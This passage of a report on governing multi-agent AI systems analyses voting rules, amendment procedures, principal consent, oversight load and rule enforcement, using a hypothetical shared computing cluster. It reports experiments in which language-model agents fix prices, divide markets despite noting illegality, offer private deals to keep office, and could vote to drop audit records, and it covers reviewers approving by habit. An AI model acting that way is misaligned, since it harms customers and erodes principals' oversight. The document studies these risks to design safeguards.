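| 6 | The other six, who can lower it | No |
| 7 | Nobody | Yes |
| 8 | Nobody | Yes |

The seven-vote rule survives for the same reason as A's rule in the cluster. Six voters want to lower the threshold and are one vote short. With these probabilities, about 94 per cent of changes would pass if six votes were enough, but only about 4 per cent pass when seven are required. A self-stable rule can therefore leave most of the group dissatisfied almost all the time. Barberà and Jackson say explicitly that they are asking which rules last, not which are best.

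Their main results depend on how much the voters differ. If an odd number of voters all have the same *p*, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if each voter favours only 1 per cent of changes. In any future vote, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one, so each wants the larger side to win.

Groups with two types of voter always have at least one self-stable rule, but groups with three types may have none. In an example with five voters, three favour half of all changes, one favours three eighths and one three sixteenths. If two votes are enough to pass a change, the two more cautious voters can raise the threshold to three. If three are required, the other three voters can lower it to two, so the threshold could go back and forth indefinitely. Barberà and Jackson prove that this cannot happen if the group rules out thresholds below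 a simple majority.

A group can also require a different majority to change its voting rule. Barberà and Jackson define a constitution as a pair (*s*, *S*), where *s* votes pass ordinary changes and *S* votes are needed to replace *s*. It is self-stable if no alternative to *s* has the support of *S* voters. Using a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule is self-stable in every group, because at least one voter always opposes raising the threshold above a simple majority and at least one opposes lowering it. The common combination of a simple majority and a two-thirds amendment rule is not always self-stable. In one group of 16, eleven voters, just over two thirds, want to lower the ordinary threshold.

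These results assume that every agent has an equal vote and that voters' preferences on each proposal are independent. But A's five agents vote as a bloc, so it is more realistic to treat the firms as the voters and give them unequal power. Gafni (2025) studies rules with unequal voting power in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*. In one result, voters are independent and equally likely to want either outcome. If those who don't mind which rule applies may vote for a change, the only rule guaranteed to survive is one that lets a single voter decide everything.

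More rules survive if indifferent voters support the existing one. Gafni proves that two further kinds of rule then last whatever forecast the voters share, and the cluster could use either. With one vote per firm, any two firms that agree already win. A different rule could help one of them only when they disagree, at the other's expense, so no two firms would both vote for it. The double majority, in which A needs one partner and the others can pass nothing without A, also survives, because A would veto any rule that made it worse off. Since both rules are self-stable, the firms need another basis for choosing between them. But if B and C accept A's veto at the start, they should not expect to vote it away later.

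Gafni also doubts that requiring a large majority for amendments protects much by itself. Whoever controls ordinary decisions may control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule ineffective. In the cluster, requiring unanimity for constitutional changes would give little protection if A's agents could choose by simple majority who maintains the program that counts the votes.

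### An amendment procedure that limits lock-in

The requirement that a vote to adopt a new threshold must itself meet that threshold comes from Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon's *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (2020). They call it posterior consistency and describe it as a rule against hypocrisy. It is one of a set of axioms, or basic requirements, that a group of equals could accept before it has any voting rule.

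The axioms about ordinary decisions lead to simple majority as the starting rule. Every vote must produce a decision, extra support must never defeat a proposal, and it must not matter who the supporters are. Together, these requirements mean a proposal passes when it has enough votes. The group must also never accept two incompatible proposals, so the threshold has to be more than half. The starting rule uses the lowest such threshold.

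Each agent reports its ideal threshold for amending the current one, and the procedure assumes that, on either side of that ideal, the agent prefers thresholds closer to it. Raising the threshold takes as many supporters as the new threshold would require, and lowering it takes as many as the current threshold requires. If several thresholds qualify, one version of the procedure adopts the one furthest from the current threshold, while a more conservative version adopts the nearest and repeats the process. Starting from simple majority, both versions end at the same threshold.

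That threshold can easily be found by hand, as the largest number *h* for which at least *h* agents want a threshold of *h* or more. In the cluster, A's five agents want seven and the other four want five. The threshold stays at five because only five agents want six or more. If B's three agents also wanted seven, eight agents would want seven and the threshold would rise to seven. A therefore cannot entrench a rule alone, although a broad agreement among agents can.

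Posterior consistency can also block a change that most voters want, as it would have in a California vote that Barberà and Jackson describe. The state required two thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 per cent of voters backed Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. Posterior consistency would have blocked the measure because its support fell short of the new threshold.

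Posterior consistency also doesn't help if the threshold is already too high. If the cluster had started with a seven-vote rule, the six agents of B and C would still be one vote short of lowering it. In *How to Amend a Constitution?*, a later version of the work, Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021) accept that a group can get stuck with a bad rule in this way. They warn that rules that are too hard to amend may lead people to reject the constitution altogether, which for the cluster might mean that B and C leave.

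Their remedy is to recalculate *h* from the agents' current ideal thresholds, as if the group were starting again from simple majority. Once A has only three agents, six of the nine want five votes, and the threshold returns to five, whatever it was before. No agent can gain by misreporting its ideal threshold. But this procedure would remove a threshold that protects a minority just as easily as one that protects A's gains. If three agents rely on a seven-vote rule for their safety and six want five votes, the threshold drops to five. The firms could use the procedure for the agents' own voting rule, but not for C's guaranteed share.

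The guarantees also assume a fixed set of equal voters, and Abramowitz and colleagues leave adding and removing members to later work. This omission is serious for AI agents because a firm can create more agents to vote whenever it needs them.

### Ambition written into the prompts

The theory shows when entrenchment is possible and benefits the agents, but not whether language-model agents attempt it. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The agents debated and passed laws over ten sessions while facing a 40 per cent budget shortfall and a severe water shortage.

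Srinivasan and Patapati created the Power-Preservation Index to measure power-seeking. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as changing rules to weaken the opposition, banning opponents from a debate or bypassing the legislature. It grades each instance as low, medium or high in severity and combines the grades into a score, with higher scores meaning more language of this kind.

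They reported results for three sets of institutions, all with first-past-the-post elections:

| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Detailed charter, free debate | Detailed charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The detailed charter halved the index, and adding a mediator halved it again. The mediator was an agent that summarised the arguments and proposed compromises. One compromise paired a temporary wealth tax with independent audits and an expiry clause to satisfy a party that feared government overreach.

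These figures are weak evidence of how agents behave when nobody asks them to seek power. The researchers gave the agents traumatic histories, hidden agendas and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters", and they ran no comparison group without these personas. One legislator threatened to cut projects in colleagues' districts unless they passed a bill, as we would expect from a model playing such a character well.

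The charter was also part of the prompt. Its instructions to legislators and the executive were to include minorities, explain trade-offs and put public welfare first. The experiment therefore compares agents instructed to behave better with agents that were not, and measures the difference largely by their language. An agent that quietly proposed raising the amendment majority from five to seven might score lower than one that made an angry speech. Srinivasan and Patapati do not report how many laws made a rule harder to repeal, and they ran each set of institutions only a few times. They also published no results for a mediator without the detailed charter, so the mediator's separate effect is unknown.

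### Managers who kept winning elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes closer to testing agents without scripting them to be ambitious. Groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. One agent, the manager, could see every contribution and spend up to ten tokens on punishments and ten on rewards. Each token spent lowered or raised another agent's income by three.

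In the versions with elections, the agents chose a manager every five rounds. The sitting manager defended its record, the candidates gave speeches and sent private messages, and the agent with the most votes won. The agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings, but their prompts gave them no ambitious personality or hidden agenda.

In groups where all five agents ran on the same model, the sitting manager won all 27 elections. In groups of mixed models, the manager lost 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Grok and Claude. If every agent had voted for itself, a random draw would have settled each tie and the manager would have lost four times out of five, so some agents must have been supporting the manager. The paper also finds that the remaining votes were divided among several challengers.

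This is evidence that the manager in office has an advantage, but not that managers can entrench themselves. Agents could not change election dates, the voting rule or the manager's powers. They may also have had little reason to replace the manager. In same-model groups, every challenger was a copy of the manager, and in the main tests of mixed groups, nearly all agents were already contributing. Testing whether elections remove bad managers would require a manager that was clearly doing harm.

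Pay had a more revealing effect. When the manager received five extra tokens a round, more models offered private deals:

| Deal offers per 100 agent-rounds | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The game gave agents an incentive to win office, but no prompt described them as hungry for power. The prompt did tell them that candidates could send "private deal messages", so they did not come up with the idea alone. The researchers did not check the classification of messages against human judgement, and one of their examples of a deal proposes that two agents contribute ten tokens each, without mentioning votes. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace. With at most five runs of each set-up and no estimate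 of the variation between runs, small differences in the table mean little.

The paper recommends term limits, and its figures suggest that these may reduce agents' gains only slightly. Averaged over the six models, agents gained about 302 tokens each under a permanent manager, 295 under an elected one and 299 when the job rotated every round. The cluster could rotate any office that controls the agenda or counts the votes, so that no firm holds the office long enough to protect rules that favour it.

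### What the experiments leave untested

There is almost no direct evidence that language-model agents entrench rules in their own favour unless their prompts encourage them to seek power. The simulated legislators were written as ambitious characters, and the elected managers could not change any rules. Neither experiment tested whether ordinary agents with a temporary majority would use it to make their rules harder to repeal.

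In a simple version of such a test, researchers could give one owner five of nine agents, tell all nine that two of the five will leave after ten rounds, and let them amend any rule. Their only instruction would be to earn as much as possible for their owners. In a comparison group, the majority would be permanent. If temporary majorities raised the amendment threshold more often than permanent ones, that would suggest they were trying to preserve their advantage, since both groups would have the same general reasons to want stable rules.

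The cluster's firms shouldn't wait for the result, because even if agents never lock in rules on their own, firm A could instruct its five agents to do so.

### Separating the power to make, apply and judge rules

Ruan and Zhang propose AgentCity, a defence in which only people can change the voting procedure. Agents write and vote on laws, fixed software carries them out, and people judge disputes and impose penalties. The laws are programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no participant can secretly alter.

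Under this design, A's agents could not raise the amendment majority to seven, but they might still get their 60 units. The automatic check on new laws covers budgets, the agents' ability to do the work, the separation of powers and consistency between tasks, but not whether the law favours one owner. Each agent also has one vote, so A can gain votes by registering more agents. It has to put down a deposit for each one, which makes extra votes more expensive, but a rich firm could still afford them.

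To catch voting blocs, AgentCity has agents rank all the options on a ballot. It flags agents whose rankings are too similar to each other and delays proposals on which they hold a critical share of the votes. This would probably flag A's five agents, but it might also flag honest agents that run on the same model and reach the same conclusions independently. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small blocs, or blocs that coordinate only on important votes, could escape detection.

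The agenda is less well protected. A system agent called the Speaker runs the debates, and the design assumes that it and the other system agents are trustworthy. Ruan and Zhang leave for future work both elections for these roles and possible misbehaviour by the agents that hold them.

Ruan and Zhang describe an evaluation but leave its results to a companion paper. The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds, ten times under each of four levels of governance. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents and instruct five of them to act as a bloc by submitting identical rankings. They predict that the system will detect at least 80 per cent of such blocs within two rounds of lawmaking, but admit that identical rankings are the easiest kind of coordination to detect. Because the bloc would be following instructions, even a successful test would not show whether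 agents form blocs unprompted.

The design also depends on the people who judge disputes. Ruan and Zhang say that if these judges are corrupt and most agents are hostile, nothing else in the system can stop the abuse. They therefore require at least five judges, limit how often one person can be the sole approver of similar decisions, and bar anyone whose own agents are involved. In the cluster, every dispute over quotas involves all three firms, so the last rule would disqualify all of them, and they would have to agree on outside judges.

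## Getting and keeping the consent of human principals

Safeguards against lock-in protect the three firms from one another's agents, but they don't help when all nine agents agree on a rule that none of the firms wants. Suppose the agents in the computing cluster find that writing usage records takes 3 of the 100 daily units, and they vote unanimously to stop keeping them. The firms' limits on record keeping should block this, but suppose the firms never set any. Each firm then gains one unit a day, which its agents can use to finish more jobs, and the firms score their agents on finished jobs.

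The firms need those records to split the monthly bill and to find out what an agent did when something goes wrong. If each firm gains 30 units a month but loses the equivalent of 60 in billing disputes and failed audits, the unanimous vote leaves every firm 30 units a month worse off. No agent has lied or broken a rule, and requiring a larger majority would not have helped.

### Four tests of an acceptable rule

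"Acceptable to the principals" is too vague to check. It can be split into four tests, each of which a rule can clearly fail:

1. *Mandate:* the rule concerns something that each principal authorised its agent to decide.
2. *No loss:* no principal is worse off with the rule than without it.
3. *Consent:* each principal agreed to the rule, or received notice of it and did not object in time.
4. *Protection of outsiders:* people who bear the rule's costs but have no agent in the vote keep what the law and the reserved rules guarantee them.

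The firms can check the mandate against each agent's written authorisation. They can estimate losses by simulation before the vote and compare them with the accounts afterwards. To check consent, they need a log of notices and replies. For the last test, they need a list of the groups the rule leaves worse off, with some measure of how much.

The vote on records fails every test. The firms authorised their agents to schedule jobs, not to decide what evidence the firms keep. Each firm loses 30 units a month, and nobody told the firms. Their customers may also need the records to find out who handled their data.

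A mandate works best when it is narrow. In the office building that Ghoroghi describes, the tenants' agent consented to any cooling plan that stayed within the relaxed temperature band that afternoon. This consent still applied when the operator's agent had to revise its plan, but it did not extend to the next day. "May lend up to five units a day until the end of March" is a better mandate for C's agent than "may negotiate about quotas".

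### Where the tests conflict

A firm can knowingly agree to a loss. For example, C might lend A some units for nothing because it expects a favour later. Consent should then prevail over the test of no loss, since C knows things about its own business that no simulation includes. Firms also sometimes refuse a rule that would benefit them, hoping to be paid to agree.

The no-loss test also depends on what "without it" means. If firm A has obtained 60 of the 100 units, any repeal leaves A worse off than before. But A loses nothing it was entitled to if the baseline is the equal division that the firms agreed to fall back on. The firms should write down this baseline before any of them has an advantage to defend.

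Protecting everyone from loss can also prevent useful trades. Suppose a batch of C's units is worth 5 to C and 8 to A, but each firm knows only its own figure. A sale would create 3 units of value. But A's agent has a reason to understate its figure and C's agent has a reason to overstate its own, so they may fail to agree. A designer could remove these incentives by charging A the value C's agent reports and paying C the value A's agent reports. Neither agent can then improve its own price by misreporting. With truthful reports, however, A pays 5 and C receives 8, so someone else has to supply the remaining 3.

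Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no general solution. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no procedure can guarantee at once that every worthwhile trade happens, that both sides take part willingly and that the scheme needs no outside money. Ghoroghi discusses the theorem in relation to the renovation of rented buildings, where a public subsidy could cover the shortfall. The cluster has no such subsidy, so the firms would do better to let some good trades fail than to force a firm into a bad one.

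These conflicts suggest an order for the tests. The protection of outsiders comes first, because the firms cannot consent on other people's behalf. The agent's mandate comes second, and only its own firm can widen it. The estimated losses can then determine what kind of consent the rule needs. Silence after notice may be enough if the simulation shows that no one loses, but a firm that stands to lose should have to agree explicitly.

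### Would the firms have agreed?

An agent that cannot reach its principal might rely on what the principal would have agreed to. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and it is central to contractualism, the view that rules are justified if the people living under them could agree to them on fair terms. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule is justified if no one could reasonably reject it.

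This question is appealing because it requires considering each person separately. A rule that cut C from 33 units to 11 might raise the number of jobs the cluster completes, but C would have a much stronger reason to reject it than A would have to insist on it. The question also gives no weight to a firm's refusal of a harmless rule if the firm is refusing only to extract a payment. It can also cover people nobody can ask, such as the tenants who will move into Ghoroghi's building next year.

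Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it cheaply on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be unfair to force the owner to sell at Monday's price on Wednesday. Similarly, Firm C might have agreed last month, before it won a large order, to sell ten units a day for very little. That does not entitle its agent to sell them at that price now.

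In the cluster, the agents would also be the ones imagining what their firms would consent to, and an agent scored on finished jobs is a poor judge of whether its firm would give up its billing records. Hypothetical consent is useful for deciding which rules are fair enough to propose, and it may be the only kind available for outsiders, but it doesn't replace actual consent from a firm that can be asked.

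### When agents and owners both gain

Price-fixing can pass the first three tests. If three firms authorise their agents to maximise profit and the agents settle on high prices, every principal gains at the customers' expense and would happily ratify the arrangement.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents would do something similar without instructions. Two simulated firms sold the same two products. In each round, an agent for each firm chose how much of each product to make, and each product's price fell as its total supply rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. The agents saw past prices and quantities and kept notes, but could not talk to each other. They ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs.

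The researchers looked for market division, in which each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. They ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions:

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit of the two firms | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban on collusion had little effect on the agents. The firms earned the most when there was no rule, so their owners would have had no reason to complain. Pairs of different models divided the market about as often as pairs of identical models, so buying agents from different developers would not have protected anyone.

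This is good evidence that agents can divide a market unprompted, but weaker evidence that customers suffer. The study measured who made what, and it did not report customers' losses. The difference matters, as the figures from the earlier experiment that it set out to replicate show. There, the price of each product was 100 minus half the number of units sold, and a unit cost 40 to make for one firm and 50 for the other, with the advantage reversed for the second product. Agents in that experiment often settled near 80 units from the cheaper producer and 5 from the other. The table compares this outcome with ordinary competition, where each firm makes its best reply to the other's output, and with a perfect cartel:

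| Per round | Competition | Perfect cartel | 80 and 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73.3 | 60 | 85 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,438 |
| Buyers' gain on each product | 1,344 | 900 | 1,806 |

Buyers gain the difference between what the units were worth to them and what they paid, and a perfect cartel takes a third of that gain. The agents that made 80 and 5 units divided the market almost completely, which counts as severe on the scale that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use. But they produced so much that buyers paid less than they would have under competition. A test for harm to outsiders should therefore measure prices as well as market shares.

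*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents instructed to value future profits highly charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive benchmark. The increase was 36 per cent with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Agents that cared mainly about immediate profit priced competitively. If the cluster's three firms each resold their spare computing through one agent, they would match the three-agent case, which had the largest increase.

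An agent may join an arrangement even after recognising that it is illegal. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 internal simulation runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate US antitrust law, then proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. It also broke 11 truces across its runs. These cartels may be less stable than human ones, but customers still pay higher prices while the cartels last.

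In the cluster, the three firms' approval cannot make such a rule acceptable. The reserved rules should forbid agreements on prices. Someone outside the firms, such as a customers' representative, should receive notice of any rule that affects buyers and have the power to suspend it.

### Five ways to ask the principals

For rules that mainly affect the firms themselves, the firms can give consent in several ways. The procedures differ most in what happens when a firm does nothing:

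| Procedure | If the firm does nothing | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The rule never starts | Changes nobody can reverse | Delay, and approval out of habit |
| Veto within a waiting period | The rule starts | Reversible changes with small possible losses | Silence may mean that nobody read the notice |
| Trial adoption | The rule ends after the trial | Changes whose effects appear quickly | Costs that arrive after the trial |
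| Sampling | The rule stays | Frequent minor changes | Harm from rules outside the sample |
| Regular renewal | The rule ends on a set date | Rules that circumstances may overtake | A growing pile of renewals |

The vote on usage records needs prior approval, because nobody can recover a record that the cluster never made. A veto only works if a firm reads its notices. Suppose a firm would object to one rule in five if it read every notice, but reads only 30 per cent of them. It stays silent on 94 per cent of rules, and would have objected to 15 per cent of those. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence that it accepts a rule, since it would object to 20 per cent of all rules anyway. If the firm read 95 per cent of its notices, it would oppose only about 1 per cent of the rules it let through.

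If any one firm could permanently block any rule, the cluster would again need unanimity, and a single firm could hold out. A veto could instead suspend the rule until the firms vote on it themselves. Two out of three would be enough to restore it, except where the rule affects a firm's guaranteed units.

Trial adoption goes further than the simulated preview in the fishery experiment of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. In a trial, the rule would actually take effect, but it would end unless the firms confirmed it. The trial has to be long enough to show the rule's drawbacks. A rule that lets agents borrow against next month's units would look good for two weeks, because more jobs would finish and the borrowed units would not yet be due, so its trial has to last until they are due.

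Renewal keeps consent up to date. A firm that accepted a queue order in January may have different work in June, and it should be asked again without having to win a vote first. It also needs a way to withdraw between renewals, provided it gives the other firms enough notice to rearrange any jobs that depended on its agreement.

### The reviewing load

Each of these procedures takes people's time. The Claude agents in Emergence World made 58 proposals in 15 days, or about four a day. At five minutes per proposal, one person could review a day's proposals in about 20 minutes. A company that ran a thousand such towns would face nearly 3,900 proposals a day, which would take 322 hours to review and need 40 full-time reviewers. The load would also be uneven. The Claude agents' town passed twelve measures on its first day, so a thousand towns that opened together would pass 12,000 that day.

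Renewals add to this. The same town put 32 new articles into its constitution. If each of a thousand populations had 32 rules to renew every 90 days, people would have another 356 renewals to consider each day.

Akkil and colleagues argue that continuous human oversight is not a solution at this scale, because it would slow the system to human speed and give up the autonomy that was the reason for using agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem oversight saturation. As agents outpace their reviewers, people come to trust the output, approve it without thinking and eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

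Companies that build agents have reached similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued for sending people only uncertain or high-impact actions. A hypothetical calculation shows the appeal. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 3,867 daily proposals, about 39, are harmful, and that tired reviewers who look at everything catch 13.6 per cent of them, the rate at which testers of a coding agent caught dangerous commands. Suppose also that reviewers with a light load catch 80 per cent of the harmful proposals they see.

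| What people review | Hours a day | Harmful rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal, tired | 322 | 5 |
| A random 5 per cent, with care | 16 | 1 or 2 |
| The riskiest 5 per cent, with care | 16 | 15 |

In the last row, people catch three times as many harmful rules in a twentieth of the time, but this assumes that a program can pick out a twentieth of the proposals that contains half of the harmful ones. Without such a program, reviewing a random sample stops less harm than even careless review of everything.

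A small random sample is still useful because it lets the firms estimate how many harmful rules the program misses. Agents that learn what the program looks for also cannot write proposals to avoid a random draw. Most of the harmful rules in this example get through under every method, so preventing harm depends mostly on the limits that people set in advance.

### Whether an approval means anything

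The catch rate of 13.6 per cent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

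Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that removes most requests for permission, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose, so a firm's billing manager might be more careful. But these caveats do not easily explain the decline over a session, and a firm that receives notices all day would probably show the same pattern.

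Actual users of the same product approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than caution. Still, the contrast is a reason to show each firm a week's rule changes as one plan, including their combined effect on the firm, instead of asking it dozens of separate questions.

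The content of a request for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A notice to firm C that says "minimum job size set to 30 units" has the same fault, because it gives the rule without its effect. The firm would answer a notice that said "none of your jobs will run."

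The Singapore report adds that attackers may deliberately wear reviewers out or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. The agents that propose a rule should therefore not write the summary that the firms read. The checking program can instead generate it from the simulated effects.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats a system as more autonomous than its documentation says if human approval is only a formality. To find out whether it is, the paper suggests evidence such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how good a sample of their decisions is. Evaluators can also plant wrong but harmless proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. The cluster's firms could plant one a month. A firm that misses most of them should lose the option of consenting by silence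 until it assigns a different reviewer.

The choice of reviewer can weaken consent as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. In firm A, a project manager with a deadline this week would approve borrowing against next month's units, but the person who pays next month's bill would not. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers and watching whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise, because those who stop asking are probably no longer checking the work.

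### Asking many people for rules

Three firms can each name a reviewer, but a rule that affects thousands of customers requires another way to find out what people will accept. One option is to ask them for principles before anyone drafts a rule. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), carried out with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, is an early example. It produced a text for training a chatbot, not rules for a group of agents, but the method could work for both.

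About 1,000 US adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by opinion, and the organisers kept only statements that had enough support in both. As with a double majority, the larger group could not impose its views on the smaller one.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

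Anthropic was unusually open about how many decisions the public did not make, and its process is better described as consultation than consent. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because earlier participants had been confused. The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove, leaving 275. Anthropic's team then merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form its training method needed. The average participant voted on 34 statements, 3 per cent of those submitted, and the published process includes no vote by the participants on the finished text.

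The method also reaches agreement by leaving out whatever divides people. For example, it left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot can work without a principle on that subject, but the cluster needs a rule on quotas. Its firms could use a process like this to find shared principles, but they would still have to vote on the quotas.

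### Scoring cooperation won by manipulation

People and agents can be talked into agreement, and a high rate of approval or cooperation doesn't reveal how it came about. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, propose an "ethical cooperation score" that multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

Cooperation is the share of agents that cooperate. Autonomy falls as agents come under more pressure, integrity falls with misleading messages, and fairness falls when some groups receive much more of the pressure than others. Because the score is the product of these measures, a regime that does very badly on one cannot make up for it on the others.

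The researchers tested the score on 80 simulated agents in a network. Every ten steps, a program chose one of six messages designed to make the agents cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the basic message, and they added others, many of them deliberately manipulative. One version of the program chose the most effective message, which was based on fear all ten times. Another filtered out messages that were frightening, misleading or too intense. The full version also preferred gentler messages and reduced their effect on the agents.

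| | Most effective message | Filter only | Full governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The ranking by cooperation is the reverse of the ranking by score. But the researchers simulated the 80 agents with equations, not language models, and the result follows from those equations. In them, exposure to messages multiplied by susceptibility both raises an agent's chance of cooperating and lowers its autonomy. Heavy persuasion was therefore certain to reduce autonomy, and the experiment doesn't show whether real people or agents would feel less free.

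De Curtò and de Zarzà point out that the program that simply chose the most effective message lost points on autonomy, integrity and fairness. Its extra cooperation made up for the lost autonomy, since cooperation multiplied by autonomy is 0.757 for that program and 0.758 under full governance. The whole difference between the two therefore comes from integrity and fairness. The advantage of full governance over the simple filter is small enough to be due to chance.

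The idea behind the score can still help judge consent. The firms could show some reviewers a neutral summary of a proposed rule and others the proposing agent's pitch. If 90 per cent approve after the pitch and 60 per cent after the neutral summary, much of the approval came from the wording, and the firms should count only the lower figure.

The score has a serious gap because it covers only the agents that cooperate. Three firms whose agents fixed prices willingly, with full information and on equal terms, would score a perfect 1. One could add a fifth factor for outsiders, such as the competitive price divided by the actual price, but a cartel that charged 36 per cent above the competitive price would still score 0.74, about the same as the best-governed simulation. Protection for outsiders therefore works better as a condition that every rule has to meet than as another factor in the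 score.

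## Making an adopted rule hold

Suppose the cluster's nine agents vote to keep every firm within its daily share, and all three firms approve the rule. The next morning, one of firm A's agents submits a job that would put A five units over its share. The scheduler, the program that starts jobs on the cluster, determines whether that job runs, and the vote did not change the scheduler.

The firms can enforce the rule by having the scheduler refuse the job, or they can let the job run and charge A a penalty. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) calls the first method regimentation, because it makes the forbidden behaviour impossible, and compares the second, sanctions, to fines. Regimentation leaves an agent less freedom, since an agent facing a fine can still decide that the job is worth the fine.

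### What each method needs

Regimentation needs a rule that a program can check before the action takes effect. The scheduler can check a daily share, since it knows each job's size and how many units A has left, but it cannot check whether an agent is using the cluster considerately. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that regimentation also leaves no room for exceptional cases, such as a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. If a disk is failing and C needs five extra units to copy its data elsewhere, the scheduler will refuse the job unless the firms have written an exception.

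Sanctions can allow for such cases, but more has to go right. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), agents that enforce a rule have to recognise a violation, choose a suitable sanction and apply it. The offender must then respond to the penalty. An agent that weighs gains against losses will break the rule whenever

gain > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

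If five extra units are worth 5 to A and the penalty is 15, the penalty deters A only if the firms catch more than one violation in three. If the extra job would save a contract worth 200, A will break the rule even if the firms catch every violation.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, distinguish rules that a large gain may override from rules that it may not. A driver in a hurry may choose to pay a speeding fine, and societies mostly tolerate this. But an agent that handles private messages should not disclose one just to close a valuable deal. Baum and colleagues argue that designers should remove such violations from the agent's options wherever they can specify them in advance. These rules can still yield to other rules, for example when a message reveals a threat to someone's safety.

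By this test, A can be allowed to overrun if it pays the firms that lost computing. No payment should make it acceptable to alter the usage records, so A's agents should have no way to do it.

### Whether agents choose enforcement

None of the self-governing groups in *Internal vs. External* proposed that members pay to punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tests whether agents will join a group that already allows this, which is easier than proposing it. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents choose between two groups, then play a public goods game within their group, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Only one group allows rewards and punishments. After the game, its members can each spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on a punishment takes away three.

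The agents cannot talk, and their labels change every round, so they cannot build reputations. Judging by the reported earnings, agents in both groups receive the additional 20 tokens, so joining the group with sanctions brings no automatic gain.

The design follows the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which many people at first preferred the group without sanctions and later moved to the other one. The table compares their results with those of the models:

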